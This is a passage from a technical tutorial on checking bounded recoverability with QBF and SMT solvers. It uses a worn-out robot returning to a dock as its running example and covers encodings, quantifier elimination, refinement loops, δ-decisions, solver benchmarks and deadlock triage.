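In the robot model, a worn-out robot can stay where it is, so every path can continue. If the engineer instead gives a worn-out robot no next state, the check can report false violations. From (1, 999), the robot can return to the dock at (0, 1000), but the path ends there after one step. No path from (1, 999) has three steps, so with k = 3 the check reports that state as a violation. It also reports (1, 998) and (2, 998), although the robot can return to the dock from both.

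One fix is to let the recovery rule include stuttering steps, which leave the whole state unchanged. The robot can then reach the dock in one move and stutter twice, so paths of exactly k steps cover all returns of at most k steps. Stuttering is harmless if the formula requires only that a path to G exists. But if the formula also requires the system to stay in G, a robot at the busy dock, which must leave at once, could meet that requirement by stuttering. Stuttering also breaks the stricter property AF≤k, that every path reaches G within k steps, because a path that only stutters outside G never reaches it.

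The other fix keeps the transition rule as it is and uses one clause per length. For each j from 1 to k, the formula states:

[T(sn, t1) ∧ ... ∧ T(tj−1, tj)] → ¬G(tj)

The engineer joins these clauses with "and" under the same "for all t1, ..., tk". For (1, 999), the clause for j = 1 is false when t1 is (0, 1000), so the check no longer reports the state. Each clause's condition is the previous one plus one more step, so the clauses can share their conditions and the formula still needs only k copies of T.

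Published tools deal with dead ends in different ways. Zhang assumes that every state has a next state. Hsu and colleagues also require this and give each terminal state a step to itself and the label "halt". Pacheco (2026) describes in *OmegaHyper* a model checker that removes states without successors when it translates certain models, keeping only states on infinite paths. In the robot variant with dead ends, every path stops after at most 1,000 steps, so this translation would remove every state.

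### Input limits and skipped depths

Two bits can encode four moves, but the robot has only three, so one code is illegal. Let Legal(v) mean that v is one of the three real moves. Under "for all", the limit has to be a condition:

[Legal(v1) ∧ Legal(v2) ∧ Legal(v3)] → [none of t0, ..., t3 is in G]

If the engineer writes "and" instead of the arrow, the illegal code makes the formula false whatever the outward moves are. The query then has no solution at any depth, and the robot passes with k = 3 despite (4, 4). The outward moves do need "and", because if Legal(u1) is the condition of an implication, the solver can choose the illegal code, which makes the implication true and produces a false violation. Omitting the limit on v1, v2 and v3 is also dangerous, because an illegal move might bring the robot back to safety in the model when the real robot can't return.

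The engineer can quickly catch most of these mistakes by running the query on a model with a known violation and on one with none, and checking that it has a solution only for the first.

A query for depth n covers only states that the system reaches in exactly n steps. In the robot model, wear equals the number of steps until it reaches 1,000, so a state with wear 900 occurs only at depth 900. Suppose the requirement is AG(w = 900 → EF≤3 G), a three-move version of the service-light property. The robot violates it at (4, 900) and (5, 900), but a single query at depth 1,000 misses both violations.

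Running a separate query for every depth from 0 to n solves this, and the first solution is also a shortest violation. A single query can cover all depths if it includes one more state, x, under "there exists", requires x to equal one of s0, ..., sn, and starts the return from x. But this combined query still requires a complete path of n steps. In the robot variant with dead ends, no path has 1,001 steps, so the combined query for n = 1,001 has no solution and the check passes. Separate queries avoid this error. Allowing stuttering steps on the outward path also avoids it, although the reported path may then contain steps in which nothing happens.

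### What an opponent adds

So far, nothing interferes with the robot once it starts to return. If someone can react to its moves, the formula needs more alternations between "there exists" and "for all".

Suppose that the only way to the dock is through one of two doors, and that a person can lock one of them. If the person locks a door before the robot sets off, the robot uses the other. If the person waits until the robot has driven up to a door, and it has no time to go round, it is stuck whichever door it chose. Let e be the locked door and v the door the robot chooses. The two violation formulas are:

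there exists e such that, for all v, the robot is stuck (false)

for all v, there exists e such that the robot is stuck (true)

The order of the quantifiers therefore determines which choices can depend on which others. With both variables under a single "for all", the robot would be stuck only if every combination of door and lock stopped it. This would treat the lock as if it were set to help the robot, much as Özkan and Würdemann's paths back to safety may rely on disturbances being harmless.

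The basic recovery violation has the form "exists, for all". If an opponent can react once during the return, the form becomes "exists, for all, exists, for all". These quantifiers range, in order, over the outward run, the first part of the return, the opponent's move and the rest of the return. Each further reaction adds two more quantifier blocks.

The complexity result in the *Technical Report* on time-bounded resilience has the same pattern. With no disruptions, the question is whether a plan exists, as when the researcher looks for a flight to the conference. With one disruption, the question is whether a plan exists such that, for every disruption, a new plan exists. In general, n disruptions give n "for all" blocks and n + 1 "there exists" blocks, or 2n + 1 in total. The result applies to progressing systems with facts of bounded size, provided it is simple to check whether a state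 is critical.

Because the problem is complete for level 2n + 1 of the polynomial hierarchy, no efficient translation can use fewer quantifier alternations unless some levels of the hierarchy are equal. The *Technical Report* uses Maude, a tool that applies rewriting rules, for its own experiments.

### QBF encodings of branching-time logic

Zhang's encoding handles full AG EF G, without a fixed recovery horizon. It uses a single bound k for all paths and increases it until the solver confirms or refutes the property. A path of k steps satisfies "always φ" only if φ holds in all of its states and the path visits some state twice, because k safe steps alone do not show that a path is safe forever. Because of this condition, AG EF G is true on a finite model if and only if the check confirms it for some k.

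The same condition would remove false alarms from the recovery query. The check would report a state only if every k-step continuation avoids G and also repeats a state. Suppose that such a state did have a path to G. A shortest one never repeats a state. If it had more than k steps, its first k steps would be a continuation without a repetition, and if it had k or fewer, it would be the start of a continuation that enters G. Both contradict what the check found, so the state really is unrecoverable. (This assumes that every state has a next state.)

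On the robot model with k = 3, the solver no longer reports (4, 4) under the extra condition, because wear rises with each step and so no continuation repeats a state. The query has no solution until depth 998, where the solver can report (3, 998), (4, 998) or (5, 998), and the robot is stranded in all three.

Testing paths for repeated states makes the formula large. Zhang's method would first refute AG EF G on the robot model at k = 996, when the robot can reach (5, 996). Checking a 996-step path for a repeated state requires comparing 496,506 pairs of states. A direct translation repeats this test for each of the 997 states on the outward path, for a total of about 495 million comparisons. The k-step check avoids these comparisons by omitting the test.

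The bounds can be much smaller on other models. Zhang's example is Peterson's algorithm, in which two processes take turns entering a critical region. One property is that, from some point on, a waiting process always gets in eventually. Zhang's tool, VERDS, refutes this at k = 4, and the model allows a process to stay in the region forever. If the property requires only that a waiting process always *can* get in, VERDS confirms it at k = 10.

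### HyperQB

HyperQB is a bounded model checker for hyperproperties, which compare several runs of a system. An example is that for every run with one secret PIN there is another with a different PIN and the same public output. Its specification language, HyperLTL, adds "for all runs" and "there exists a run" to the front of an LTL formula. To refute "for every run A there exists a run B such that ψ", Hsu and colleagues give the solver a formula of the form

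there exists A such that, for all B, K_A ∧ (K_B → ¬ψ)

where K_A and K_B are the unrolled models for the two runs. This is the shape of the recovery query, and A and B can follow different models, just as operation and recovery can follow different rules.

In HyperLTL, both runs begin in a starting state, but a return begins wherever the outward run has reached. An engineer can account for this by adding a marker to run A that may switch on once, at any moment. The property then requires run B to copy A until the marker switches on, and to reach G within k steps after that. This makes the formula larger because "for all" now covers the copied states too. For the robot at n = 4 and k = 3, it covers all eight states of run B, compared with three states in the direct query.

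A bounded check also needs a rule for what happens after the last step. Hsu and colleagues offer four:

| Reading | Treatment of what is still open at the bound | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| pessimistic | counts as not fulfilled | a solution is a real violation |
| optimistic | counts as fulfilled | no solution means that the property holds |
| halting versions of both | the run has ended, so nothing is open | either answer, if all runs end within the bound |

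The k-step check corresponds to the optimistic reading of "the system never returns to G", because it treats a system that hasn't returned within k steps as one that never will. A pessimistic check of unbounded recoverability would instead miss both the stranded robots and the slow ones, because no finite number of steps can establish that a robot never returns.

The halting readings require a model whose only loops are steps from a terminal state to itself. The robot model fits them unusually well because wear halts every run within 1,000 steps. At that bound, a halting check could prove or disprove AG EF G. Most systems that operate indefinitely don't have this structure.

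The 2020 method has no test for loops, so it cannot always settle the question for systems that do not halt. Hsu, Sánchez and colleagues (2023) added such tests for formulas with at most one alternation in *Efficient Loop Conditions for Bounded Model Checking Hyperproperties*. These tests are harder to design than those for LTL because the runs may start to repeat at unrelated times. According to Pacheco, they cover properties in which the inner condition must always hold, and they require the tool to list the states of the model under "for all".

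The current version of HyperQB can use SMT as well as QBF. *HyperQB* (Hsu, Rabizadeh and colleagues, 2021, revised October 2025) describes this version, 2.0, which accepts models in NuSMV, a model-checking language, or Verilog, a language for circuits. With an SMT solver, it can also handle programs with infinitely many states. The manual lists the SMT solver Z3 as the default and QBF as an option. In a recovery query, SMT lets the engineer keep distance and wear as numbers or bit-vectors instead of translating them into separate true-or-false variables.

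Pacheco ran this version with its SMT encoding on 120 benchmarks, alongside OmegaHyper, which lists states explicitly and has no step bound. One family of robot-planning problems has the same "exists, for all" form as a recovery violation. On the instance labelled 40², HyperQB took 4.6 seconds and OmegaHyper took 0.9. On 60², they took 366 and 1.1 seconds. Across all benchmarks, OmegaHyper settled 37 that none of the three bounded tools could, and 34 of those required a proof that no witness exists. The bounded tools settled four that OmegaHyper could not, all with short witnesses in very large models. These results favour the unrolled formula for finding recovery failures a few steps from the start of a large system, but the robot's first stranded state is 996 steps from the start.

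## Solving the formula

To decide a recovery query, a solver must handle the "for all" quantifier over returns. It can either rewrite the formula without the quantifier or replace the quantifier with a list of particular returns.

### Eliminating the quantifier

Quantifier elimination turns a formula into an equivalent one without quantifiers. In a recovery check, it is used to compute the recovery regions R_1, R_2, ... as explicit formulas. A state is in R_(j+1) if it is in G or if some input leads from it to R_j, so computing each new region means removing one "there exists".

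The robot has only three moves, so the engineer can replace "there exists a move" with three copies of the formula for R_j, one per move, joined by "or". The first round starts from d = 0 and gives "d = 0, or d = 1 and w ≤ 999". Without simplification, each round triples the number of times the test d = 0 appears and adds one more, so R_5 contains 364 such tests and R_20 about 5.2 billion. Yet the short formula "d = 0, or d ≤ 5 and d + w ≤ 1000" describes both regions.

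Writing out the cases can still help on finite models. *Table-based Quantifier Elimination* (2026) tests a preprocessor, xmt-lib, that does this before the solver starts. On seven benchmarks translated from other kinds of solver, adding xmt-lib raised the number solved within 60 seconds from one to six for Z3 and from zero to three for cvc5.

If an input can be any number in a range, there are infinitely many cases, but linear arithmetic still allows elimination. Suppose that d and w are real numbers, and that in one step the robot can drive any distance v from 0 to 1 towards the dock, which adds v to its wear. To reach d = 0 in one step, it must choose v = d, so R_1 is 0 ≤ d ≤ 1 and d + w ≤ 1000. A state is in R_2 if some v satisfies

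0 ≤ v ≤ 1 and w + v ≤ 1000 (the move is possible)

0 ≤ d − v ≤ 1 and (d − v) + (w + v) ≤ 1000 (the new state is in R_1)

In the last inequality v cancels, leaving d + w ≤ 1000. The others give v two lower bounds, 0 and d − 1, and three upper bounds, 1, d and 1000 − w. A suitable v exists exactly when no lower bound is greater than an upper bound, which gives six inequalities:

0 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ d, 0 ≤ 1000 − w

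d − 1 ≤ 1, d − 1 ≤ d, d − 1 ≤ 1000 − w

Two of these are always true, and two more follow from d ≥ 0 and d + w ≤ 1000. This leaves 0 ≤ d ≤ 2 and d + w ≤ 1000.

This method, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, pairs every lower bound with every upper bound. With 10 of each, removing one variable turns 20 inequalities into 100. If the splits stay even, removing a second variable leaves 2,500 and removing a third leaves 1,562,500. Many of these inequalities are usually redundant, but finding out which takes more computation. Whole numbers also require divisibility conditions. For example, "there exists v with 2v = d" becomes "d is even". For polynomials over the real numbers, the standard method is cylindrical algebraic decomposition. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018) note in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* that its complexity is doubly exponential and that it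 cannot handle functions such as sine.

Once the solver has a formula for R_k, the recovery check becomes ordinary bounded model checking, with the states outside R_k as the bad states. The same formula works at every exploration depth, and if no step leads out of R_k, it can be used to prove recovery for all depths at once.

A k-step check needs only k rounds of computing predecessors, but without a fixed k, the regions of an infinite model may never stop growing. Calvanese, Ghilardi and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Formal Modeling and SMT-Based Parameterized Verification of Multi-Case Data-Aware BPMN*, which checks business processes, such as hiring, that read and update a database. Their model checker starts from the bad states and repeatedly computes predecessors. They identify classes of models for which its answer is correct whenever it stops, but need further restrictions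 to guarantee that it stops.

### The refinement loop

The refinement loop avoids computing the regions. It keeps a list of known recoveries, initially empty, and alternates between two queries that contain no "for all":

1. Find an outward run to a state outside G from which every recovery on the list fails. If there is none, the check passes at this depth.
2. Find a recovery of at most k steps from that state. If there is none, the state is a violation. Otherwise, add the recovery to the list and return to query 1.

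Kong and colleagues call this method counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a name that comes from work on generating programs. They call the recovery the "counterexample" because it refutes a candidate violation. *Solving QBF with Counterexample Guided Refinement* (2026), first published in 2012, applies the idea to quantified Boolean formulas.

On the robot model with k = 5, the loop can run as follows if the solver keeps its list from one depth to the next:

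| Depth | Candidate | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, since the robot is at the dock | |
| 1 | (1, 1) | back five times |
| 2 to 995 | none | |
| 996 | (5, 996) | none, so this is a violation |

"Back five times" is more than the robot needs at (1, 1), but the extra moves do no harm because it has already reached the dock. The same five moves return it to the dock from any state with d + w ≤ 1000. Up to depth 995, wear is at most 995 and distance at most 5, so this one recovery excludes every candidate. At depth 996, a robot at distance 5 gets only as far as (1, 1000) before it wears out. The whole run takes 1,000 solver calls, only two of which search for a recovery.

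A different choice at depth 1 makes the loop longer. If the solver returns "back once, then stay four times", the recovery works only from distance 1. The next depth then produces the candidate (2, 2), the one after that (3, 3), and so on. If the solver returns the shortest recovery each time, it adds four other recoveries to the list before it reaches "back five times" at depth 5.

The loop needs many more instances if the engineer puts the states of the return under "for all" instead of the inputs. Each instance is a sequence of states with particular wear values, so a return that starts from wear 1 cannot be used for a robot with wear 2. Even at a single depth, the first state of an instance is one step away from at most three distances, while the robot can be at four or five distances from the dock. The loop therefore needs at least two new instances at every depth from 4 to 995, or nearly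 2,000 in total.

The loop always ends in a finite model, because each round excludes at least one candidate, but it may run forever in a continuous one. This can happen with the robot that can drive any distance v from 0 to 1, when k = 1. From d = 0.3 it gets home with v = 0.3, but that value doesn't work from any other distance. The solver could then propose d = 0.31, d = 0.305 and so on, without end.

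### Instances that cover many states

For the continuous robot, the solver needs an instance that contains a formula, such as "drive the distance d", instead of a number. Model-based projection finds such formulas by doing only the part of quantifier elimination needed for the current candidate.

In the earlier elimination for R_2, the lower bounds on v are 0 and d − 1. For a candidate at d = 1.5 and w = 10, the larger is d − 1. Substituting v = d − 1 into the constraints gives 1 ≤ d ≤ 2 and d + w ≤ 1000, so a single instance excludes every state in that range. For a candidate with d below 1, the larger lower bound is 0, and substituting v = 0 excludes the states with 0 ≤ d ≤ 1 and d + w ≤ 1000. Because there are only two lower bounds, the loop needs at most two instances. Z3, cvc5 and YicesQS, an extension of the solver Yices, all use versions of this idea for linear arithmetic.

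Solvers have other ways to choose instances when the formula contains arrays or functions with few known properties. *LLM-Guided Quantified SMT Solving over Uninterpreted Functions* (2026) describes the most common one, E-matching. The solver picks a pattern from the quantified formula, such as f(x), and looks for terms of that shape elsewhere in the problem. If it finds f(3) and f(a), it tries x = 3 and x = a. An unrolled robot query consists of arithmetic and comparisons, so E-matching has little to match. Model-based quantifier instantiation is more like the refinement loop. The solver builds a candidate solution for the part without quantifiers, checks it against the "for all" part, and uses any values that violate the "for all" part as the next instance.

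No single strategy is best on every problem. *From MBQI to Enumerative Instantiation and Back* (2025) compared a prototype with several solvers on 22 problems based on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The prototype solved more problems than cvc5 did with either of two settings, but four fewer than cvc5 did with its best setting. It also solved a problem that no other SMT solver in the test could solve. If a solver gets stuck on a recovery query, it therefore makes sense to try other settings before reducing k or n.

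### What "unknown" means

In a recovery query, "sat" means that the solver has found a violation, and "unsat" means that there is none at this depth. Many solvers can also return "unknown", often when they have no useful instances left to try but haven't excluded every candidate.

The two definite answers need different kinds of evidence. For "unsat", it is enough to find a few recoveries that together cover all the candidates, however the solver came across them. For "sat", the solver must show that no recovery at all works from some state. *Inductive Satisfiability Certification for Universal Quantifiers and Uninterpreted Function Symbols* (2026) notes that current SMT solvers are designed mainly for "unsat", and gives a very simple formula on which they fail:

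f(0) = 0 and, for all x, f(x + 1) = f(x) + 1

The function f(x) = x satisfies this, but the solvers' usual methods can't confirm it because the formula has no finite model.

An engineer should never count "unknown" as a pass, but a test script that looks only for "sat" will do so. If the solver can print its last candidate, the engineer can replay the outward run and search for a recovery from the one state it reaches, which is a query without "for all".

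### Results from the solver competition

SMT solvers compete every year on collections of problems. Few of these are recovery queries, so the results are only a rough guide, but they show which kinds of formula cause trouble. SMT-COMP's *BV (Single Query Track)* (2025) covers 1,040 quantified bit-vector problems. The three best solvers did as follows, with the number of "sat" answers in brackets:

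| Solver | Solved within 20 minutes | Solved within 24 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| cvc5 | 952 (225) | 689 (62) |
| YicesQS | 886 (230) | 842 (206) |
| Bitwuzla | 839 (232) | 792 (218) |

cvc5 solved the most formulas overall but was slower than Bitwuzla and YicesQS at finding solutions, which in a recovery check are the violations. It would be sensible to run Bitwuzla or YicesQS briefly at each depth, then give cvc5 more time on any formulas left unsolved.

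Quantified linear integer arithmetic was harder. In SMT-COMP (2025), the winner, Z3-alpha, solved 234 of 300 problems, and cvc5 solved 223. Both solved all 123 unsatisfiable problems, so they missed only satisfiable ones. If recovery queries follow the same pattern, a timeout is no reason to expect the check to pass.

Nonlinear arithmetic lowers the success rate further. In SMT-COMP's *Equality_NonLinearArith (Single Query Track)* (2025), the winner, cvc5, solved 6,722 of 10,232 problems. More time might help with some of the rest, since cvc5 hit the time limit on all but four of the 2,541 nonlinear integer problems it left unsolved in SMT-COMP's *UFNIA (Single Query Track)* (2025). But in SMT-COMP's *ANIA (Single Query Track)* (2025), where the problems also contain arrays, the best solver solved only 9 of 78. Of its other 69 runs, only 7 timed out, and 62 stopped early without an answer.

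Solvers do much better without quantifiers. SMT-COMP (2025) reports that 10,523 of 10,703 quantifier-free bit-vector problems were solved. This supports programming the refinement loop by hand when a quantified solver fails, since both of the loop's queries are quantifier-free. Quantifier-free solvers are also gaining from parallel hardware. KIT (2026) reports that Bitwuzllob, which combines Bitwuzla with a system for running solvers in parallel, won the 64-core track for quantifier-free bit-vectors by a wide margin in 2026. That result may not carry over to the loop, because the track used separate problems and the loop keeps adding constraints to the same one.

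### Deciding up to a small error

Models with sines, exponentials or differential equations are beyond exact methods in general. With the sine function, even SMT without quantifiers is undecidable over the real numbers. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, therefore relax the question. The user chooses a small positive number δ, and the solver returns one of two answers:

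- unsat: the formula has no solution.
- δ-sat: the formula has a solution after δ-weakening, which loosens each condition by δ. For example, x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ.

The first answer is exact, and the second is approximate. When both are true, the solver may return either. If every variable has a bounded range, an algorithm can always produce one of the two answers. For formulas without "for all", the problem is NP-complete if they contain exponential and trigonometric functions, and PSPACE-complete if they contain differential equations that meet a smoothness condition (Lipschitz continuity).

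A recovery query describes a violation, so a pass is exact but a failure may be a false alarm. Gao and colleagues defend such alarms in ordinary bounded model checking, arguing that a system can hardly count as safe if a tiny disturbance would make it unsafe. The same argument applies to a recovery that succeeds by less than δ.

*δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) gives a procedure that uses a different relaxation, which makes the "true" answer exact instead. The procedure establishes either that a formula is true or that a slightly stricter version of it is false. Given the violation formula, it would report only real violations, but it could miss a violation if the formula is true by only a very small margin.

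Weakening can also make a recovery query meaningless. If G is d = 0, "outside G" means d > 0, which weakens to d ≥ −δ. Since d is never negative, the weakened condition always holds, and the solver may report a violation even for a robot at the dock. Giving G some width avoids this. If G is d ≤ 0.1 and δ is 0.001, the solver can report a state only if d stays at 0.099 or more throughout every attempted return.

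The relational form of the query has a similar problem. Under "for all", the condition that t1 follows from s appears in negated form, as "t1 is greater than f(s, v) or less than f(s, v)". Weakening turns this into "t1 is at least f(s, v) − δ or at most f(s, v) + δ", which is always true. Quantifying over inputs and substituting the next-state function avoids this. It also prevents the error of up to δ that each next-state equation would otherwise allow in the outward run. Over 996 steps with δ = 0.001, those errors could add up to almost 1 in the robot's distance.

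Kong and colleagues extended δ-decisions to exists-forall formulas by changing the refinement loop. Their algorithm keeps a box, which is an interval of possible values for each outward variable, instead of proposing individual candidates. It looks for a recovery that works somewhere in the box, then removes the values that the recovery rules out. When this no longer shrinks the box, the algorithm cuts the box in half. If no boxes remain, the answer is "unsat". If a box is small enough and the algorithm still cannot remove it, the answer is "δ-sat".

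The search for a recovery is also numerical, with its own error δ′, so it might return one that falls just short of G. Such a recovery may remove nothing from the box, and the algorithm could then report a tiny box that doesn't contain even an approximate violation. Kong and colleagues prevent this by requiring each recovery to succeed by a margin ε, with δ′ < ε < δ. They also improve each recovery with local optimization before using it, because a recovery with a wider margin tends to exclude more of the box. In the robot model, "back five times" has the same advantage over "back once".

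The solver dReal implements δ-decisions for formulas without "for all". According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), it also produces logical proofs of its answers, which engineers can use to certify a control design in a theorem prover.

### Sizes and times from self-stabilizing protocols

Research on self-stabilizing protocols gives some idea of how hard these formulas are to solve at realistic sizes. The solver has a harder task there than checking a fixed model, because it must find the protocol's rules as well as ensure they lead to recovery.

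In *Synthesis of a simple self-stabilizing system*, Gascón and Tiwari (2014) looked for rules for four machines in a ring. Each machine has two true-or-false variables and can read those of its neighbours. The ring is in a legitimate state when exactly one rule can fire, and it must reach such a state from any starting state, whichever enabled rule fires at each step. They fixed a template for the rules and a number of steps, c, and gave a QBF solver the statement that every way of filling in the template allows some run that is not in a legitimate state after c steps. If the solver refutes this statement, the refutation contains rules that work.

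| Template | c | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| one rule, the same for every machine | 4 | about 1.5 minutes | no such rules |
| one rule, the same for every machine | 8 | 2.5 minutes | no such rules |
| one rule, the same for every machine | 16 | 6 minutes | no such rules |
| two rules per machine | 4 | 10 minutes | no answer |
| two rules, two machines alike | 4 | about 15 minutes | no answer |
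| two rules, fewer options, two variables fixed | 12 | under 30 seconds | rules found |

With the first template, quadrupling the number of steps made solving take about four times as long. With a second rule, even the four-step problem was too hard. Its formula had 128 universal variables and 23,273 existential ones, and although a preprocessor cut the clauses from 91,714 to 15,338, the solver still gave no answer within ten minutes. Narrowing the template by hand did help. This suggests that removing unnecessary inputs may help a recovery check more than shortening the paths.

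The step count also affected whether the solver found correct rules. With c = 4, it found rules for the narrowed template, but they failed a later check without a step limit, because the formula required a legitimate state after the fourth step and did not constrain later states. With c = 12, the solver found rules that do stabilize the ring, and an ordinary model checker proved this in a few seconds. These rules never let some of the machines move, so Gascón and Tiwari added the condition that every machine must have moved, which led to the result in the last row. With c = 11, the template had no solution.

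Faghih, Bonakdarpour and colleagues used no step limit in *Automated Synthesis of Distributed Self-Stabilizing Protocols* (2018). Their formula assigns each state a number that must rise with every step outside the legitimate states. The numbers can't rise forever in a finite model, so every run must recover. They also synthesized weakly stabilizing protocols, which guarantee only that some run from each state recovers.

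For a token ring of three processes, which has 27 states, the stronger property took 4.21 seconds to solve and the weaker one took 1.91. Adding a fourth process raised the number of states to 81 and the times to 748.81 and 100.03 seconds. But the weaker property isn't always faster to solve: for four processes arranged in a tree, it took 26.8 seconds, compared with 16.07 for the stronger one.

### Matching the method to the model

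In this table, "exact" means correct for the chosen n and k.

| Kind of model | Method to try first | Guarantee | Usual cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, with true-or-false variables or short lists of values | Refinement loop, or writing out the cases if there are few | Both answers exact | Too many inputs, or instances that each exclude few states |
| Linear arithmetic | Model-based projection, or full elimination if the regions stay simple | Both answers exact | Rapid growth of the formulas, or timeouts on queries that have a violation |
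| Bit-vectors | A quantified bit-vector solver, then a hand-written refinement loop | Both answers exact, including overflow | Timeouts on long unrollings with many input bits |
| Nonlinear, integers or polynomials | Instantiation, or cylindrical algebraic decomposition for small real polynomials | Exact when the solver answers | "Unknown", timeouts, or doubly exponential cost |
| Nonlinear, with sines or exponentials | δ-decision with bounded variables | Pass exact, failure correct only up to δ | A safe set without width, or too many small boxes |
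| Hybrid, with differential equations and jumps | δ-decision with limits on jumps and time | Pass exact, failure correct only up to δ | Errors that build up over the steps, or the cost of solving the equations |

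## When the check fails: recoveries that take longer than k

A failed check produces a run from the start to a state outside R_k. The solver's answer doesn't show whether the system needs more than k steps to return to safety from that state or can never return. In the robot model with k = 3, the violations include (4, 4), from which the robot can return in four moves, and (5, 996), from which it can never return.

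Slow recoveries can greatly outnumber lost states. The robot can reach 1,999 states outside R_3 and can still get home from 1,984 of them. If the engineer runs the query depth by depth, every violation from depth 4 to 995 is a slow recovery.

### Restarting from the reported state

To tell the two apart, the engineer starts a second analysis in the reported state:

1. Replay the outward run and copy the complete state it ends in, including timers and internal counters.
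2. Make that state the only starting state, and use the recovery rule as the transition rule.
3. Ask, with no limit on the number of steps, whether the system can reach G.
4. If it can, note the length of the path and check that every move on it is one the system could really make. If it can't, keep the proof.

The query concerns one known state, so it needs no "for all". From (4, 4), the solver finds a path that takes the "back" step four times and ends at (0, 8).

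To prove that (5, 996) cannot reach G, we have to rule out paths of every length. An invariant can do this. Here, that means a set of states that includes (5, 996) but no state in G, and that no step leaves. The states with d ≥ 1 and d + w ≥ 1001 form such a set. Moving back lowers d by 1 and raises w by 1, so d + w stays the same, and no other move lowers it. The robot can enter the dock only from distance 1 with wear of at most 999, where d + w is at most 1000. Model checkers can often find such sets automatically, for instance with the IC3 algorithm.

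It makes sense to run two searches in parallel, one for longer and longer paths to G and one for an invariant. If neither finishes, the state remains undecided, and the engineer should not count it as a slow recovery.

The engineer can also use a slow recovery in the rest of the check. Adding "back four times" to the refinement loop's list of known recoveries excludes every other state that it returns to safety. The next violation is then (5, 5), which leads to "back five times", followed by (5, 996). Three restarts are enough to sort all the violations up to depth 996. After these additions, the loop no longer tests three-step recoverability, so the engineer needs a separate record of the recoveries that were too long.

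### Escapable and unescapable deadlocks

Chip designers have a similar problem with deadlocks, in which part of a chip stops responding. They usually check that the design always eventually responds. This property fails if there is even one run in which the design never responds. If a response stays possible throughout that run, engineers call the deadlock escapable. The deadlock is unescapable if the design reaches a state from which it can never respond. Only an unescapable deadlock violates AG EF G, where G is the set of states in which the design responds.

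Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification Best Practices*, an article on a sponsored blog, gives a procedure for tools that can't distinguish escapable deadlocks from unescapable ones. The failed check produces a run that ends in a loop without a response. The engineer starts the design in the looping state instead of the reset state and asks the tool for any run that produces a response. If the tool finds one, that run shows the event that ends the deadlock. If the tool proves that none exists, the deadlock is unescapable.

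The article recounts a search for a known bug in a processor's cache. The first failures were escapable. In one, the model allowed a counter never to reach its final value, and in another, the component on the other side of an interface never replied. The engineers excluded both with fairness constraints, which assume that some event eventually happens. The next failure was unescapable, and the designers recognized it as the bug. Further runs showed that their first repair was incomplete. Later, the engineers spent a few days checking other state machines in the cache. They ignored many escapable deadlocks and found no unescapable ones, but the tool didn't complete all the proofs.

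Arditi, Abikhattar and colleagues (2020), in *Easy deadlock verification and debug with advanced formal*, describe how Arm uses a tool from Mentor that runs both checks on each assertion. They compare an escapable deadlock to a koala that could climb down from its tree but doesn't want to, and an unescapable one to a raccoon in a cage. The two results together determine what the engineer does next:

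| Can a run wait forever? | Can the design get stuck for good? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | none, since there is no deadlock |
| yes | no | examine the event that ends the deadlock |
| yes | yes | report a design bug |
| yes | undecided | debug the run |
| no | undecided | check that the fairness constraints are correct |

A deadlock may end through an event that nobody wants to rely on, such as a warm reset or a fatal memory error that returns the design to its idle state. Arditi and colleagues exclude such events with a constraint and run the check again. An engineer triaging a robot's slow recovery should do the same if the recovery includes an event such as a technician carrying the robot.

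At Arm, escapable deadlocks were frequent in the state machines of an instruction fetch unit, and the ways out of them were acceptable. A few deadlocks were unescapable. Some were design bugs that no other method had found, and others exposed problems in the model's abstractions and constraints. The proofs took a few minutes, and the extra check added no overhead. The engineers also examined an arbiter that shares a data cache among six requesters. The usual check failed and would have needed many fairness constraints, but the check for unescapable deadlocks eventually produced proofs. Arditi and colleagues also mention a few critical bugs in a credit-based protocol.

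Both sources are engineers' accounts of their own practice, and Mentor sells the tool that Arm used. Neither measures how much time the distinction saves.

The engineers in the Semiconductor Engineering article also considered a bounded check that requires a response within N cycles. In their experience, a small N produces false failures, and the tool is very unlikely to finish if N is in the hundreds or thousands. Arditi and colleagues also find it hard to choose N for watchdog timers in simulation. These checks require a response on every run, so the experience applies only roughly to k-step recoverability, where one path is enough. But raising k to remove false alarms makes the formula grow in the same way.

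### Doubling the path length

If legitimate recoveries take hundreds of steps, the engineer needs a way to check long returns without one copy of the transition rule per step. One way is to define paths by repeated doubling. Let P_m(s, t) mean that the system can get from s to t in at most 2^m steps:

P_0(s, t): s = t ∨ T(s, t)

P_(m+1)(s, t): there exists x such that P_m(s, x) ∧ P_m(x, t)

Ten doublings cover 1,024 steps. But each doubling uses the previous formula twice, so P_10 still contains 1,024 copies of T when written out. A "for all" lets both halves of the path share one copy:

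P_(m+1)(s, t): there exists x such that, for all u and v,

[(u = s ∧ v = x) ∨ (u = x ∧ v = t)] → P_m(u, v)

Now the whole formula contains T once, and each doubling adds only a few states and the equations between them. The midpoint x must be quantified before u and v. Otherwise, the solver could choose a different midpoint for each half, and the two halves wouldn't meet.

The drawback is that the quantifiers alternate more often. In a recovery violation, no such path leads to G, and this negation swaps every "there exists" with "for all". With ten doublings and the outward run in front, the query has 21 blocks of quantifiers instead of two.

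Solvers have performed poorly on this. In *Space-Efficient Bounded Model Checking*, Katz, Hanna and Dershowitz (2005) tried general-purpose QBF solvers on ordinary reachability problems from 13 Intel test cases. The solvers solved almost none of the doubled formulas. They did no better on a second kind of formula, which also has a single copy of T but describes every step of the path. They solved 3 of 234 instances of it, while a SAT solver solved 184 of the corresponding unrolled formulas. A procedure that Katz and colleagues wrote specifically for the second kind of formula solved 143.

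Jussila and Biere (2006), in *Compressing BMC Encodings with QBF*, compared doubling with plain unrolling on nine models that have a reachable bad state. Four of them are typical:

| Model | Steps to the bad state | Unrolling | Unrolling without substitution | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| texas.parsesys3 | 8 | 0.1 s | 9.1 s | 8.8 s |
| nusmv.tcas1 | 10 | 0.9 s | 42.3 s | 56.7 s |
| texas.twoproc4 | 19 | 0.3 s | 147.4 s | 213.3 s |
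| nusmv.tcas5 | 23 | 3.3 s | 51.4 s | 81.9 s |

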